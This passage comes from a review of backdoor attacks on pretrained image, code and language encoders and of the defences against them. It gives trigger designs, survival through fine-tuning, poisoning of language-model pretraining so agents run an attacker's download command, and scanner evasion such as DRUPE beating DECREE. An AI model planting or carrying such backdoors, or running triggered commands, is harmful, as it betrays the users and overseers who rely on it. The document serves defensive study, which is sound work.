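A backdoor seems to survive fine-tuning better when the encoder has already learned the expected task. During poisoning, the backdoor formed early, reaching a success rate above 90% while the encoder's accuracy on the aerial photographs was still about 20%. Jin and colleagues saved versions of the encoder at different points after this and fine-tuned each one. Versions that were more accurate on the task before fine-tuning tended to have a stronger backdoor afterward (a correlation of 0.54). This fits the idea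 that fine-tuning damages the backdoor less when the encoder already puts the target class in the right place.

It can't be the whole explanation, because Hibernated's encoder was 68% accurate before fine-tuning and the attack still mostly failed. The trigger also matters. When Jin and colleagues replaced their trigger with random noise, a wave pattern or Latent Backdoor's trigger, the encoder learned the backdoor but largely lost it in fine-tuning. In the TransTroj experiments, however, a backdoor with a wave-pattern trigger survived fine-tuning on two of three tasks.

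They also derive a bound on how far the builder's weights can drift from those in the attacker's rehearsal. If $d_0$ is the distance between the two sets of weights at the start, the distance after $T$ training steps is at most

$$d_T \le (1+\eta L)^T d_0 + \frac{\rho}{L}\Big((1+\eta L)^T - 1\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and $\rho$ is the largest difference between the gradients on the builder's data and on the attacker's. A small $\rho$ means the attacker guessed the task well. But if $\eta L$ is 0.01, the factor $(1+\eta L)^T$ grows to about 7 after 200 steps and more than 400 million after 2,000, so the bound guarantees nothing about a long training run. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why the backdoor comes back and that the evidence for its return is experimental.

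### Different data for the attacker and the builder

In the tests above, the attacker's and the builder's pictures came from the same dataset but did not overlap. In a harder test, the attacker used RESISC and the builder used UC Merced, another collection of aerial photographs, whose 21 classes also include "parking lot". A third test used Camelyon17, which contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue labeled "tumor" or "no tumor". The builder trained on images from three hospitals, and Jin and colleagues measured the attack on images from a fourth. The target class was "no tumor", because a missed cancer can delay treatment.

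The table gives Jin and colleagues' results with ResNet-50 after full fine-tuning. It lists no ordinary success rate for NeuBA because they treat it as an attack meant only to cause errors.

| Attack | UC Merced: success rate | UC Merced: flip rate | Camelyon17: success rate | Camelyon17: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 94.11% | 87.46% | 91.94% | 71.81% |
| FAB | 25.31% | 17.93% | 87.75% | 58.34% |
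| Hibernated | 18.99% | 12.33% | 88.34% | 63.26% |
| Latent Backdoor | 5.43% | 0.14% | 57.02% | 1.89% |
| NeuBA | – | 0.41% | – | 0.34% |

The ordinary success rate can be misleading when there are only two classes. On Camelyon17, Latent Backdoor had a success rate of 57.02%, although the trigger changed the prediction for only 1.89% of the tumour images. If half of the test images show no tumour, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would already have a success rate of 50%, and the changed predictions would add about one point. Most of the rest would be tumours that the classifier missed even without the trigger.

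On UC Merced, Poison-then-Hide is clearly the strongest attack. On Camelyon17, its flip rate was 8.55 points above Hibernated's, but both rates are uncertain by more than 12 points either way. Hibernated and FAB did far better on Camelyon17 than on UC Merced, so clean fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove the backdoors from these older attacks either.

Jin and colleagues designed the winning attack and also ran its rivals, as is common in papers on data-only attacks. This may have weakened FAB's results more than the others', because FAB was designed for language models and had to be adapted to images.

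### How closely the attacker has to guess

To find where their attack stops working, Jin and colleagues tested it on two sets of digits. The attacker prepared an encoder with photographs of house numbers, with the digit 2 as the target. The flip rate was 45.22% when the builder also fine-tuned on house numbers, but only 0.04% when the builder fine-tuned on handwritten digits. The classes were the same ten digits and the finished classifier was 99.39% accurate, so the difference in style was enough to defeat the attack.

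Fine-tuning can also erase the backdoor if the builder happens to have correctly labeled copies of most of the pictures the attacker poisoned. This is unlikely with private data, but less so when the builder and the attacker take their pictures from the same public dataset.

The attack was weaker on encoders trained without labels than on the ResNet-50 in the table above, which is an ordinary ImageNet classifier. On DINOv2, which is self-supervised, the flip rate was 39.74% on UC Merced and 40.47% on Camelyon17. On CLIP it was 48.91% on UC Merced, but this version of CLIP had also been trained further on ImageNet's labels. Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP is harder to attack because clean fine-tuning changes its embeddings more. A flip rate of about 40% after full fine-tuning would still be a serious problem for anyone who uses DINOv2, and no earlier attack in the comparison exceeded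 6% on that encoder with UC Merced.

The backdoor can also survive when a builder fine-tunes only a few weights. In a single run, low-rank adaptation trained 2.54% of a smaller network's parameters, and the attack still succeeded 54.98% of the time.

### Defences that wear off

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences. Neural Cleanse, a detector Shen and colleagues also used, flagged none of five released encoders. It flagged one of five finished classifiers but identified the wrong classes. DECREE, which looks for unusually small triggers in the encoder itself, flagged nothing.

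Other defences try to repair the model. Fine-Pruning removes rarely used units, and MIMIC retrains the model to imitate a reference encoder. The table shows the attack's success rate on RESISC after each repair and again after clean fine-tuning. "Clean" and "pruned" describe the reference encoder that MIMIC imitates.

| Repair | Model repaired | Right after repair | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
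| None | Released encoder | 0.01% | 87.05% |
| Fine-Pruning | Released encoder | 0.16% | 60.46% |
| Fine-Pruning | Finished classifier | 20.13% | 47.63% |
| MIMIC, clean | Released encoder | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| MIMIC, clean | Finished classifier | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| MIMIC, pruned | Released encoder | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| MIMIC, pruned | Finished classifier | 2.89% | 25.06% |

Further training on clean data made the attack stronger in every row, and builders would often do this training anyway. Pruning cut the finished classifier's accuracy from about 93% to 62%, and fine-tuning restored the accuracy but also brought back much of the backdoor.

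Two newer defences did no better. MARTINI retrains the model on reconstructed triggers, but the attack success rate was still 81.50% after the builder's fine-tuning. DeDe, which filters suspicious inputs, also rejected 79–89% of clean pictures. CLIP-Inspector, which applies only to CLIP models, was the only effective defence. It flagged all five backdoored models and cut the attack success rate to 2.15%, with 95.07% accuracy on clean pictures.

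The attacker in Poison-then-Hide designs his trigger to fool models that he has fine-tuned from a clean encoder, so the trigger might also work on a classifier that has no backdoor, as Chen and colleagues found with BLTO's trigger. The main comparison doesn't include a clean encoder to test this, but the MIMIC results offer some evidence. After MIMIC had made the encoder imitate a clean one, fine-tuning brought the success rate back only to 19.93%. If the trigger were enough on its own, the rate should have returned to near 87%. So the backdoor in the weights probably accounts for most of the attack's success, at least on ResNet-50.

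### A backdoor that needs a prompt

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also depends on the builder's training to activate a backdoor, but the builder leaves the network's weights unchanged. It attacks visual prompt learning, a way to reuse an image classifier with little computation. The builder trains a border of pixels, called a prompt, and adds it to every picture. The network then outputs one of its original classes, and a fixed table maps that class to one of the builder's. For instance, "goldfish" might map to "automobile".

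The attacker alternates between two steps. He learns a prompt as the builder would, and then he alters the network, with the prompt in place, to lower the loss

$$\ell = \gamma\,\ell_{\text{trigger}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{pre}}$$

The three terms, weighted by $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, reward the target answer on triggered pictures, correct answers on the builder's kind of picture, and correct answers on ImageNet. All three terms are necessary for a usable result. With only the trigger term, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, but accuracy on ImageNet fell to 3.13%.

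With ResNet-50, the attack succeeded 98.66% of the time on CIFAR-10, 99.19% on house numbers and 96.92% on satellite images, against baselines of 12.44%, 22.96% and 10.68%. The attacker doesn't control the builder's prompt, but a prompt of a different shape made little difference in a test on a smaller network. The attacker does need to know the task and have similar data. When Yang and colleagues prepared the smaller network with STL-10 instead of CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 97.64% of the time on CIFAR-10. When they prepared it with photographs of faces, the model's accuracy fell to 11.50%, which is about chance and too low for anyone to deploy it.

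Yang and colleagues say that the backdoor stays dormant until both the prompt and the trigger are present. They report that the trigger alone made the network give the target answer on 0.10% of ImageNet pictures, the same as for a clean network. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* repeats this figure. However, the results of this test look wrong. For all three networks, the backdoored version misclassified the same share of triggered pictures as the clean version, to two decimal places. With ResNet-50 that share was 24.16%, yet the backdoored ResNet-50 misclassified about 28% of ImageNet pictures without the trigger. The trigger may have improved the network's accuracy, but it is more plausible that somebody entered the clean network's results twice.

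The result for one defence, CLP, is also more encouraging than the paper suggests. CLP stopped the attack, but Yang and colleagues count it as a failure because accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. A clean network with a prompt reached only 54.10% in the same setting, so most of the lost accuracy was a gain the attacker had added by training the network on the builder's task.

That improvement makes the altered network attractive. With ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 51.58% with the clean network to 91.04% with the backdoored one. But BadBone provides little evidence on whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, because the network stays frozen. Yang and colleagues also have not tested the attack on a self-supervised encoder. Their three main networks are ImageNet classifiers, and they leave CLIP to future work. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no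 record of the attack in deployed systems.

### Encoders for source code

Encoders such as CodeBERT learn from large amounts of unlabelled source code, and developers of code tools then fine-tune them for particular tasks. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, attacks these encoders before release.

The study tests three pre-trained models on three software engineering tasks. After users fine-tuned the models on clean data, the attack succeeded 91.62% of the time on average, and the models performed 1.26% worse than normal. Existing defences that check inputs for triggers did not detect the attack.

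Evidence from code encoders is useful because these encoders, unlike ResNet-50, are self-supervised. But it may not carry over to images. A trigger in code can be a snippet that never runs, and the attacker can insert exactly the same tokens in any program. A trigger in a photograph has to remain recognisable against changing backgrounds and, if it is on a real object, under changing light and angles.

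### Poisoned text that outlasts clean training

All the attackers in this section so far have altered the weights. Language models provide the best evidence on whether a backdoor planted through data alone can survive later training. Like self-supervised encoders, they learn from unlabelled data, much of it from the web. Developers then train them further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and behave safely.

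*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* measures how much poisoned text an attacker needs. The experiments used 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and more clean text for larger models. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

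That study did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. A separate experiment planted a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model's language from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The backdoor's success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier training. The study therefore raises the possibility that continued clean training could eventually remove some backdoors.

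Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found independent evidence that poisoning works in pre-training, though they didn't test the claim about a near-constant number. They trained a version of OLMo-2, an open language model, with ten unrelated experiments in the same run. One experiment repeated a study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, who had poisoned a fixed percentage of the data for the first OLMo models and found that the backdoors often survived post-training. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted two backdoors, one that made the model repeat its prompt (0.1% of the data) and one that made it produce gibberish (0.01%). Both worked, but they were measured before any safety training, so the results don't show whether the backdoors would survive it.

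Another experiment in the same run shows how much a model can forget. When the training text included the answers to some test questions four times, the model's score on those questions rose by about one percentage point, compared with 19 points when the answers appeared 144 times. Material that appears only a few times in a long training run may have little effect on the final model, so an attacker has to supply enough poisoned data for the backdoor to survive the rest of training.

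*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) follows a backdoor from pretraining through post-training. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. They then used three stages of clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The attacker wanted the agent to run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program whenever it encountered a trigger.

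The experiments used two kinds of trigger: a string of rare characters, and ordinary file paths that contain a certain company's name. The table gives the success rates for the largest model after each stage.

| Trigger | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file paths | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

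These figures aren't comparable with the success rates of image attacks, because Hu and colleagues let the agent try each request 32 times and counted a success if it ran the command at least once. If an agent runs the command with probability $p$ on each try, it does so at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^{32}$. A $p$ of about 8% gives 92.7%, and a $p$ of about 0.35% gives 10.5%. If some requests are more vulnerable than others, the average probability per try is higher than these estimates. The result is still serious, because attackers may well get many tries against a deployed agent.

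The attack was stronger in larger models. With ordinary file paths, the final success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. Clean models never ran the command. Like the backdoor in Poison-then-Hide, this one became effective only after fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues didn't have to hide it, because before fine-tuning the model hadn't learned the format in which agents give commands.

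The attack's success also depended on how the attacker wrote the poisoned text. Some of it imitated conversations in which an agent sees the trigger and runs the command. That text led to a final success rate of 3.2% with ordinary file paths, compared with 92.7% for ordinary documents that state the rule as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a learned response but doesn't correct a false belief that the model can apply in new situations.

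### From text to images

These results suggest that an upstream attack can remain harmful after clean training, even when the attacker can only publish data. Part of the mechanism may also apply to images. The file paths contain ordinary words that also occur in clean text, while the rare characters hardly ever do, and the file-path backdoor was much stronger. TransTroj's trigger, which shares features with real pictures of the target class, also lasted better than a plain patch. However, Hu and colleagues' two triggers also differed in where they appeared, with the file paths in the user's request and the rare characters in material unrelated to the task.

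But an attacker who poisons text has two advantages over one who poisons unlabelled images. He can write down the behaviour he wants, much as Carlini and Terzis did with captions. The language model also keeps the same kind of output after post-training, so the command he chose still means the same thing, whereas an image encoder gets a new classifier whose classes may not include the attacker's target.

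The finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can backdoor a language model is harder to apply to images. It supports Saha and colleagues' suggestion that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. But the figure of 250 documents is for making a language model produce gibberish, and nobody has run the same kind of test on image encoders, keeping the number of poisoned images fixed as the dataset grows. For the more complicated behaviour that Hu and colleagues studied, 2,500 documents containing the rare characters gave a final success rate of only 1.4%, even with 32 tries.

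For images, the evidence that backdoors survive full fine-tuning comes from attacks in which the attacker alters the encoder's weights and prepares for fine-tuning. The success rates for data-only attacks on image encoders come mostly from linear probes on frozen encoders. Saha and colleagues did fine-tune a masked autoencoder, but their attack might have failed on it even without fine-tuning. A better test would be to poison a contrastive encoder's training data with Noisy Alignment, the most dependable data-only attack, and then fine-tune all the encoder's weights on clean images.

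## What each threat model asks of a defender

A backdoor that survives clean training has to be found or removed, and who can do that depends on how it got in. An honest provider who trained on scraped photographs still has them and can search for poisoned ones. Someone who downloads the finished encoder usually has only the weights. A customer who sends pictures to a provider's server and gets embeddings back has neither the data nor the weights, and can only look for strange behaviour in the embeddings. Searching the pre-training data doesn't protect against a dishonest provider, because he holds the data.

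### Searching the pre-training images

PatchSearch, a 2023 defence by Tejankar and colleagues, looks for small pasted squares like those in SSL-Backdoor. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces PoisonCAM, which keeps most of PatchSearch's procedure but finds the square in each picture differently.

The defender first trains an encoder on the suspect data, backdoor included, and sorts the images into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings. PoisonCAM then blacks out a window of an image at 256 random positions and checks which cluster the image falls into each time. The image usually stays in its original cluster, but if covering one spot moves it to another, that spot probably contained the trigger.

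Each mask $j$ gets a score $a_j$. The score is 1 if the picture changes cluster, and otherwise a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the picture's distance from the centre of its cluster. The suspicion attached to a pixel $p$ is the average score of the masks that covered it:

$$A(p) = \frac{\sum_j m_j(p)\,a_j}{\sum_j m_j(p)}$$

where $m_j(p)$ is 1 if mask $j$ covers the pixel and 0 if it doesn't. As an invented example, suppose 20 masks cover a pixel inside the trigger. Fifteen of them move the picture to another cluster and the other five score 0.4 each, so the pixel gets 17/20, or 0.85. A pixel in the grass behind the dog, whose masks all score 0.2, gets 0.2.

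PoisonCAM cuts the most suspicious window out of an image and pastes it on 1,000 others. A window containing a real trigger should move many more of them into a different cluster than an ordinary patch, such as grass, would. To save time, PoisonCAM tests a few images from each cluster and repeatedly drops the clusters that look least suspicious, so it examines only about 8,000 of ImageNet-100's 127,000 images. It then uses the 20 most suspicious windows overall to train a classifier to recognise poisoned images. The defender deletes every image the classifier flags and trains a new encoder on the rest.

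Qian and colleagues tested both defences against SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100, with 0.5% of the images poisoned. The table gives averages over ten target categories.

| | No defence | PatchSearch | PoisonCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 38.8% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 69.3% | 66.9% | 69.7% |
| Images removed | – | 12,808 | 1,571 |
| Poisoned images found | – | 84.4% | 98.7% |
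| Share of removed images that were poisoned | – | 5.4% | 49.3% |

PatchSearch discarded about a tenth of the dataset, which probably explains its lower accuracy. The attacks that still succeeded were mostly on two categories, laptops (24.5%) and pirate ships (15.1%), while the success rate on the other eight averaged about 1%. Qian and colleagues ran PatchSearch themselves, so its designers might have gotten better results.

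i-CutMix, a much simpler measure, also did well. It mixes pieces of different training images, which tends to break up a pasted square. With "Rottweiler" as the target, it gave higher accuracy than PatchSearch and kept the attack success rate low, without requiring a search. I'm less sure it would help against Noisy Alignment, whose poisoned images are already two images pasted together.

PoisonCAM's evaluation covers a narrow threat model. Every trigger was a square 50 pixels wide, and the search window was 60 pixels wide. CTRL and BLTO spread a faint trigger over the whole picture, so no window of that size could hide it. Qian and colleagues didn't test composite pictures either. Because the method cleans a dataset, it can't defend against an attacker who alters the weights after training.

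### Scanning a downloaded encoder

A user who has only the weights can look for a backdoor's effect on the embedding space. BadEncoder gives all triggered pictures nearly the same embedding, so adding one small pattern to any two pictures makes their embeddings nearly identical. With a clean encoder, the same effect should require a much larger pattern. Feng, Tao and colleagues used this difference to build a scanner called DECREE, described in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*.

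DECREE takes a set of ordinary images and searches for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$. For each pixel, the mask sets how much of the original the pattern replaces:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot t$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. It looks for the smallest mask that gives the changed images an average similarity of more than 0.99. (Feng and colleagues define the mask the other way round, which must be a slip, because minimising it would then make the pattern as large as possible.) DECREE compares the size of the result with the largest size an image could have, and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1. Roughly speaking, if covering 6% of the picture is enough to make everything look alike, the encoder is suspect, and if it takes 15%, the encoder passes.

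Feng and colleagues used DECREE to scan 444 encoders. It flagged 330 of the 333 with backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds, required no labels and worked with images from a different dataset. Scanning doesn't reduce accuracy because it doesn't change the encoder, but a user must still replace or repair a flagged encoder.

These results are excellent, but they mostly cover attackers who alter the encoder's weights. Feng and colleagues describe an attacker who adds samples to the training set, but they made 297 of the 333 backdoored encoders with BadEncoder's method, which alters the weights. Of the encoders made this way, they kept only those with an attack success rate of at least 99%. They made the other 36 by poisoning captions, as Carlini and Terzis did, and DECREE caught 33 of those. They acknowledge that DECREE may fail on SSL-Backdoor, whose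 effect is weaker, and on CTRL, whose trigger is faint.

A release-stage attacker can also try to evade DECREE by clustering the triggered pictures less tightly. When Feng and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about DECREE, the encoder passed the scan, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They took this to mean that an attacker can't easily evade the scan and keep a high success rate. DRUPE spreads the triggered pictures out and still succeeds almost as often as BadEncoder, which suggests that an attacker can do both. DECREE also flagged none of the encoders in Jin and colleagues' Poison-then-Hide tests.

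### Training a clean copy

A user can train a new encoder to imitate a suspect one on clean images, without first deciding whether the suspect one has a backdoor. The trigger never appears in those images, so the copy should learn the useful behaviour but not the backdoor. Saha and colleagues proposed this kind of distillation when they introduced SSL-Backdoor, and MIMIC and SSLDefender also train a clean copy.

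In MIMIC, which Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, introduced, the suspect encoder is the teacher and the copy starts from random weights. The copy minimises

$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

on a small set of clean images. $L_0$ is the distance between the two encoders' embeddings of the same image, and $L_1$ is an ordinary contrastive loss, which trains the copy on the images directly. $L_2$ compares the parts of the picture that each layer responds to in the two networks. It gives more weight to layers whose output has more mutual information with the final embedding, meaning that knowing one tells you more about the other.

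The experiments support these weights better than Han and colleagues' theorem, which says that mutual information with the final embedding can only rise from layer to layer. The theorem holds for any network in which each layer's output depends only on the layer before, with or without a backdoor, so it can't show where the harmless features are. In the experiments, a copy trained only on clean images, without the attention term $L_2$ or the layer weights, still had an attack success rate of 69.04%. Perhaps some clean images contain bright patches that partly activate the white-square backdoor, and the copy learns from the teacher's response to them.

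The table compares MIMIC with three of the defences that Han and colleagues borrowed from supervised learning. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on clean images, both averaged over six combinations of pre-training data and downstream task.

| Defence | BadEncoder | SSL-Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.67% / 76.30% | 50.68% / 72.92% |
| Fine-tuning the encoder on clean images | 17.54% / 68.17% | 16.94% / 70.37% |
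| Fine-Pruning | 20.99% / 69.64% | 20.48% / 70.44% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 18.69% / 71.48% | 17.31% / 70.78% |
| MIMIC | 8.14% / 76.77% | 9.84% / 74.46% |

MIMIC's remaining attack success rates are close to what a clean classifier would produce by chance. Its average accuracy is slightly misleading because, with BadEncoder, the copies gained about 7 points on house numbers but lost 2 to 4 points on each of the other four combinations.

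The main tests use small encoders and cover these two attacks, both with a white square as the trigger. They leave out faint triggers, DRUPE and composite pictures. The clean set was 2,000 images, or 4% of CIFAR-10's training data. The same share of DINOv3's data would be about 68 million images, and we can't tell from small experiments whether a large encoder would need that many. The images don't all have to be clean, since MIMIC still lowered the attack success rate when a quarter of them were poisoned.

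Distillation doesn't always remove a backdoor, either. BASK (2025), a backdoor attack on self-supervised encoders, survives distillation. Jin and colleagues also found that later fine-tuning can restore part of a backdoor that MIMIC has suppressed.

### Can defences from supervised learning work?

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that defences from supervised learning fail in contrastive learning because the two kinds of model learn backdoors differently. A supervised model learns the backdoor more or less separately from its real task, so a defence can look for training images that form their own group or remove the few units that respond to the trigger. In contrastive learning, the encoder learns the trigger as one more feature of the target class. The poisoned images then lie among real images of that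 class, and a defence that removes the features they share also damages the encoder's representation of the class.

CTRL's simplified model also supports this, since its trigger works only if the trigger and the target class have similar embeddings. Qian and colleagues provide some independent evidence, having measured an SSL-Backdoor attack during training and found that the backdoor grew as the encoder got better at its real task. With "goose" as the target, there were 115 false positives after 20 passes through the data, when the encoder was about 25% accurate. There were 1,223 after 100 passes, when it was 64% accurate, and 1,888 after 180. By contrast, in Poison-then-Hide, where the attacker trains with labels, the backdoor formed well before the encoder was accurate.

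I find the mechanism convincing, but the conclusion about defences is too broad. In Han and colleagues' tests, six defences from supervised learning cut SSL-Backdoor's average success rate from 50.68% to between 10.57% and 20.48%. They lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points, a smaller loss than against BadEncoder. If entanglement were the main obstacle, SSL-Backdoor should have been harder than BadEncoder to remove without losing too much accuracy.

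The argument also applies much less to release-stage attacks like BadEncoder, whose triggered pictures form the kind of tight group in the embedding space that DECREE searches for. Even in a data-only attack, a trigger can be entangled with the class in the embedding space but still be a separate object in the picture. PoisonCAM works because it can cover a square trigger without covering the dog in the same picture. The hardest case for a defender is a trigger like CTRL's, which is not separate in either the embedding space or the picture.

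### Checking each input

A user who can only send pictures to an encoder can't repair it, but can reject suspicious outputs. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the finding that large encoders trained independently tend to represent the same images as similar. If a suspect encoder represents a goose as a Rottweiler while two trusted encoders represent it as a goose, the mismatch signals a problem.

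The defence runs every picture through the suspect encoder and, by default, through DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two public encoders that the user trusts. Their embeddings have different sizes and meanings, so a small network translates them into a shared space. The score for a picture is

$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s, h_k) + \beta$$

where $h_s$ is the translated embedding from the suspect encoder, $h_k$ is the one from trusted encoder $k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. Training uses only clean images. It raises the score when all the embeddings come from the same picture and lowers it when they come from different ones. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = -5$, for instance, an average similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 4, and 0.2 gives −3. A related network goes further and replaces a suspicious embedding with one that fits what the trusted encoders found.

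Chen and colleagues tested this repair against seven attacks on an image encoder, including SSL-Backdoor, CTRL, BLTO, Noisy Alignment, BadEncoder and DRUPE. The average attack success rate fell from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. No other defence in this section has matched these results across as many attacks.

The test was narrower than the list of attacks suggests. The seven attacks' success rates averaged 99.18%, so each must have succeeded at least 94% of the time, but SSL-Backdoor's success rates in its original paper were mostly below 40%. Chen and colleagues planted each backdoor by further training a finished encoder, with an extra loss term that preserved its normal behaviour, rather than by training an encoder from scratch on poisoned data. This is closer to a release-stage attack that uses the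 data-only attacks' triggers. A weak backdoor from real poisoning might shift the embeddings less and be harder to notice.

They also prove that the average score gap between matched and mismatched embeddings is at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder and the trusted ones. The proof assumes that mismatched embeddings come from two pictures drawn at random, but an attacker's mismatches aren't random. If the trigger makes the suspect encoder embed one breed of dog as another, the mismatch between the encoders may be very small.

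The defence fails if the trusted encoders share the backdoor. In a test with four trusted encoders, compromising SigLIP2 alone raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 25.7%, and compromising DINOv2 as well raised it to 70.3%. Compromising any one of the other three alone had no such effect. Encoders trained on the same scraped images could in principle pick up the same backdoor without anyone targeting them individually.

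A user who trusts DINOv2 and only needs a general image encoder could simply use DINOv2 instead of the suspect encoder. Building on the suspect encoder can still make sense, for instance if it specialises in X-rays.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a trusted encoder or any data beyond the picture it is testing. It divides the picture into 256 patches and masks them one after another in random order, recording the embedding each time, until three quarters are masked. The embedding of a clean picture drifts gradually during masking. The embedding of a triggered picture hardly moves while the trigger still works, then jumps when too much of the trigger is missing. BackdoorIDS measures how far apart the first five embeddings are, uses a multiple of that distance to group the whole sequence, and flags the picture if it finds more than one group.

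| Attack | Triggered inputs caught | Clean inputs wrongly flagged | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.78% | 17.38% | 79.11% → 65.69% | 4.53% |
| DRUPE | 82.75% | 19.18% | 74.99% → 55.95% | 7.59% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.08% | 28.38% | 57.48% → 42.49% | 6.92% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.84% | 25.76% | 61.39% → 46.92% | 4.12% |

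The BadCLIP attack alters CLIP and uses an optimised patch as the trigger. The accuracy figures count every flagged clean picture as an error, which is fair if the system refuses to answer when it flags a picture. Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy acceptable in exchange for security, but I doubt many users would agree. In their tests, 5% of the inputs carried a trigger. If only one picture in 10,000 does, even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table produces about 1,700 false alarms for each real attack. The main comparison includes only attacks that alter the weights.

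*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an embedding still describes its picture. It trains an image generator to reconstruct pictures from the suspect encoder's embeddings, then uses DINOv2 to compare each reconstruction with the original. If a picture of a goose comes back as a banana, the encoder has probably responded to a trigger. DEFUSE caught between 75.5% and 98.0% of triggered pictures across four data-only attacks and three that alter the weights. The SSL-Backdoor encoder in this test had a success rate of 51.2%, which makes it a more realistic example of a data-only backdoor than those in the Platonic Defense tests.

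DEFUSE can also clean a training set, but it needs an additional classifier, trained on 10,000 clean images, to do this effectively. Chen and colleagues let each defence remove up to 10% of a dataset in which 1% of the images were poisoned. Without the classifier, DEFUSE found 43.8% of SSL-Backdoor's poisoned images, and the attack's success rate after retraining was still 49.1%. With it, DEFUSE found 99.8% and the success rate fell to 0.1%. PatchSearch with the same kind of classifier did almost as well on this attack (98.3% and 0.9%). On pictures with poisoned captions, however, PatchSearch found only 26.9% and left a success rate of 93.0%, while DEFUSE with the classifier found all of them.

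### One user with a downloaded encoder and web data

Suppose an engineer at a small firm needs a traffic-sign classifier. She downloads an encoder "adapted for traffic signs" from a model-sharing site, collects 5,000 labelled photographs from the web, and plans to fine-tune all the weights. Every attacker described in the earlier sections could have compromised the encoder or the photographs.

A defender who downloads a pre-trained encoder can't run PatchSearch or PoisonCAM on the pre-training images, because she doesn't have them. Her best protection against a malicious republisher is to use the original developer's encoder and check that the file matches the official release. This check isn't possible for an adapted version, which has no official release to compare with, and it can't detect a dishonest developer or poisoned pre-training data.

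She does have the weights, so she can run DECREE first. If it flags the encoder, she has a good reason to choose another. If it doesn't, she can be reasonably confident that the encoder has no standard BadEncoder backdoor, but it could still have a DRUPE backdoor, one with a faint trigger, or a dormant one like that in Poison-then-Hide.

Training a clean copy is harder for her. MIMIC needs clean images representative of the encoder's training data, but she has only 5,000 pictures of traffic signs from strangers. A copy trained on those alone might lose much of the general ability she downloaded the encoder for. She could add images from a public research dataset, but nobody has shown how many a large encoder would need.

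The labelled photographs are easier to check than the encoder. At ten seconds each, one person could look through all 5,000 in about 14 hours and correct the wrong labels. This would stop an attacker who pastes a trigger, such as a small square, on speed-limit signs and labels them "stop", but not one who pastes it on real stop signs and labels them correctly, unless the reviewer noticed the same square in many photographs. The second attack is weaker if the encoder is clean, because the classifier can already recognise those signs without the trigger.

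After fine-tuning, she can test the finished classifier with Neural Cleanse or STRIP, which detected the downstream attack on masked image models when the attacker had poisoned half the labelled data. She could also use the newer run-time tests to check the pictures her system receives. If she used the Platonic Defense or DEFUSE, she would have to train its detector on the fine-tuned encoder, because fine-tuning changes the embeddings. BackdoorIDS needs no training, but its false-alarm rates mean it would reject at least one clean picture in six.

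| Attacker | Her most useful check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons pre-training images | DEFUSE on incoming pictures | About 15% of SSL-Backdoor's triggered pictures and 25% of CTRL's, at DEFUSE's published rates |
| Alters weights with BadEncoder | DECREE | Little, if the trigger is a patch |
| Alters weights with DRUPE | DEFUSE or BackdoorIDS | Nearly a fifth of triggered pictures |
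| Plants a dormant backdoor | Run-time tests after fine-tuning | Unknown |
| Mislabels web photographs | Checking the labels by hand | A few mistakes by the reviewer |
| Adds correctly labelled photographs with a trigger | Looking for repeated patterns | Faint triggers |

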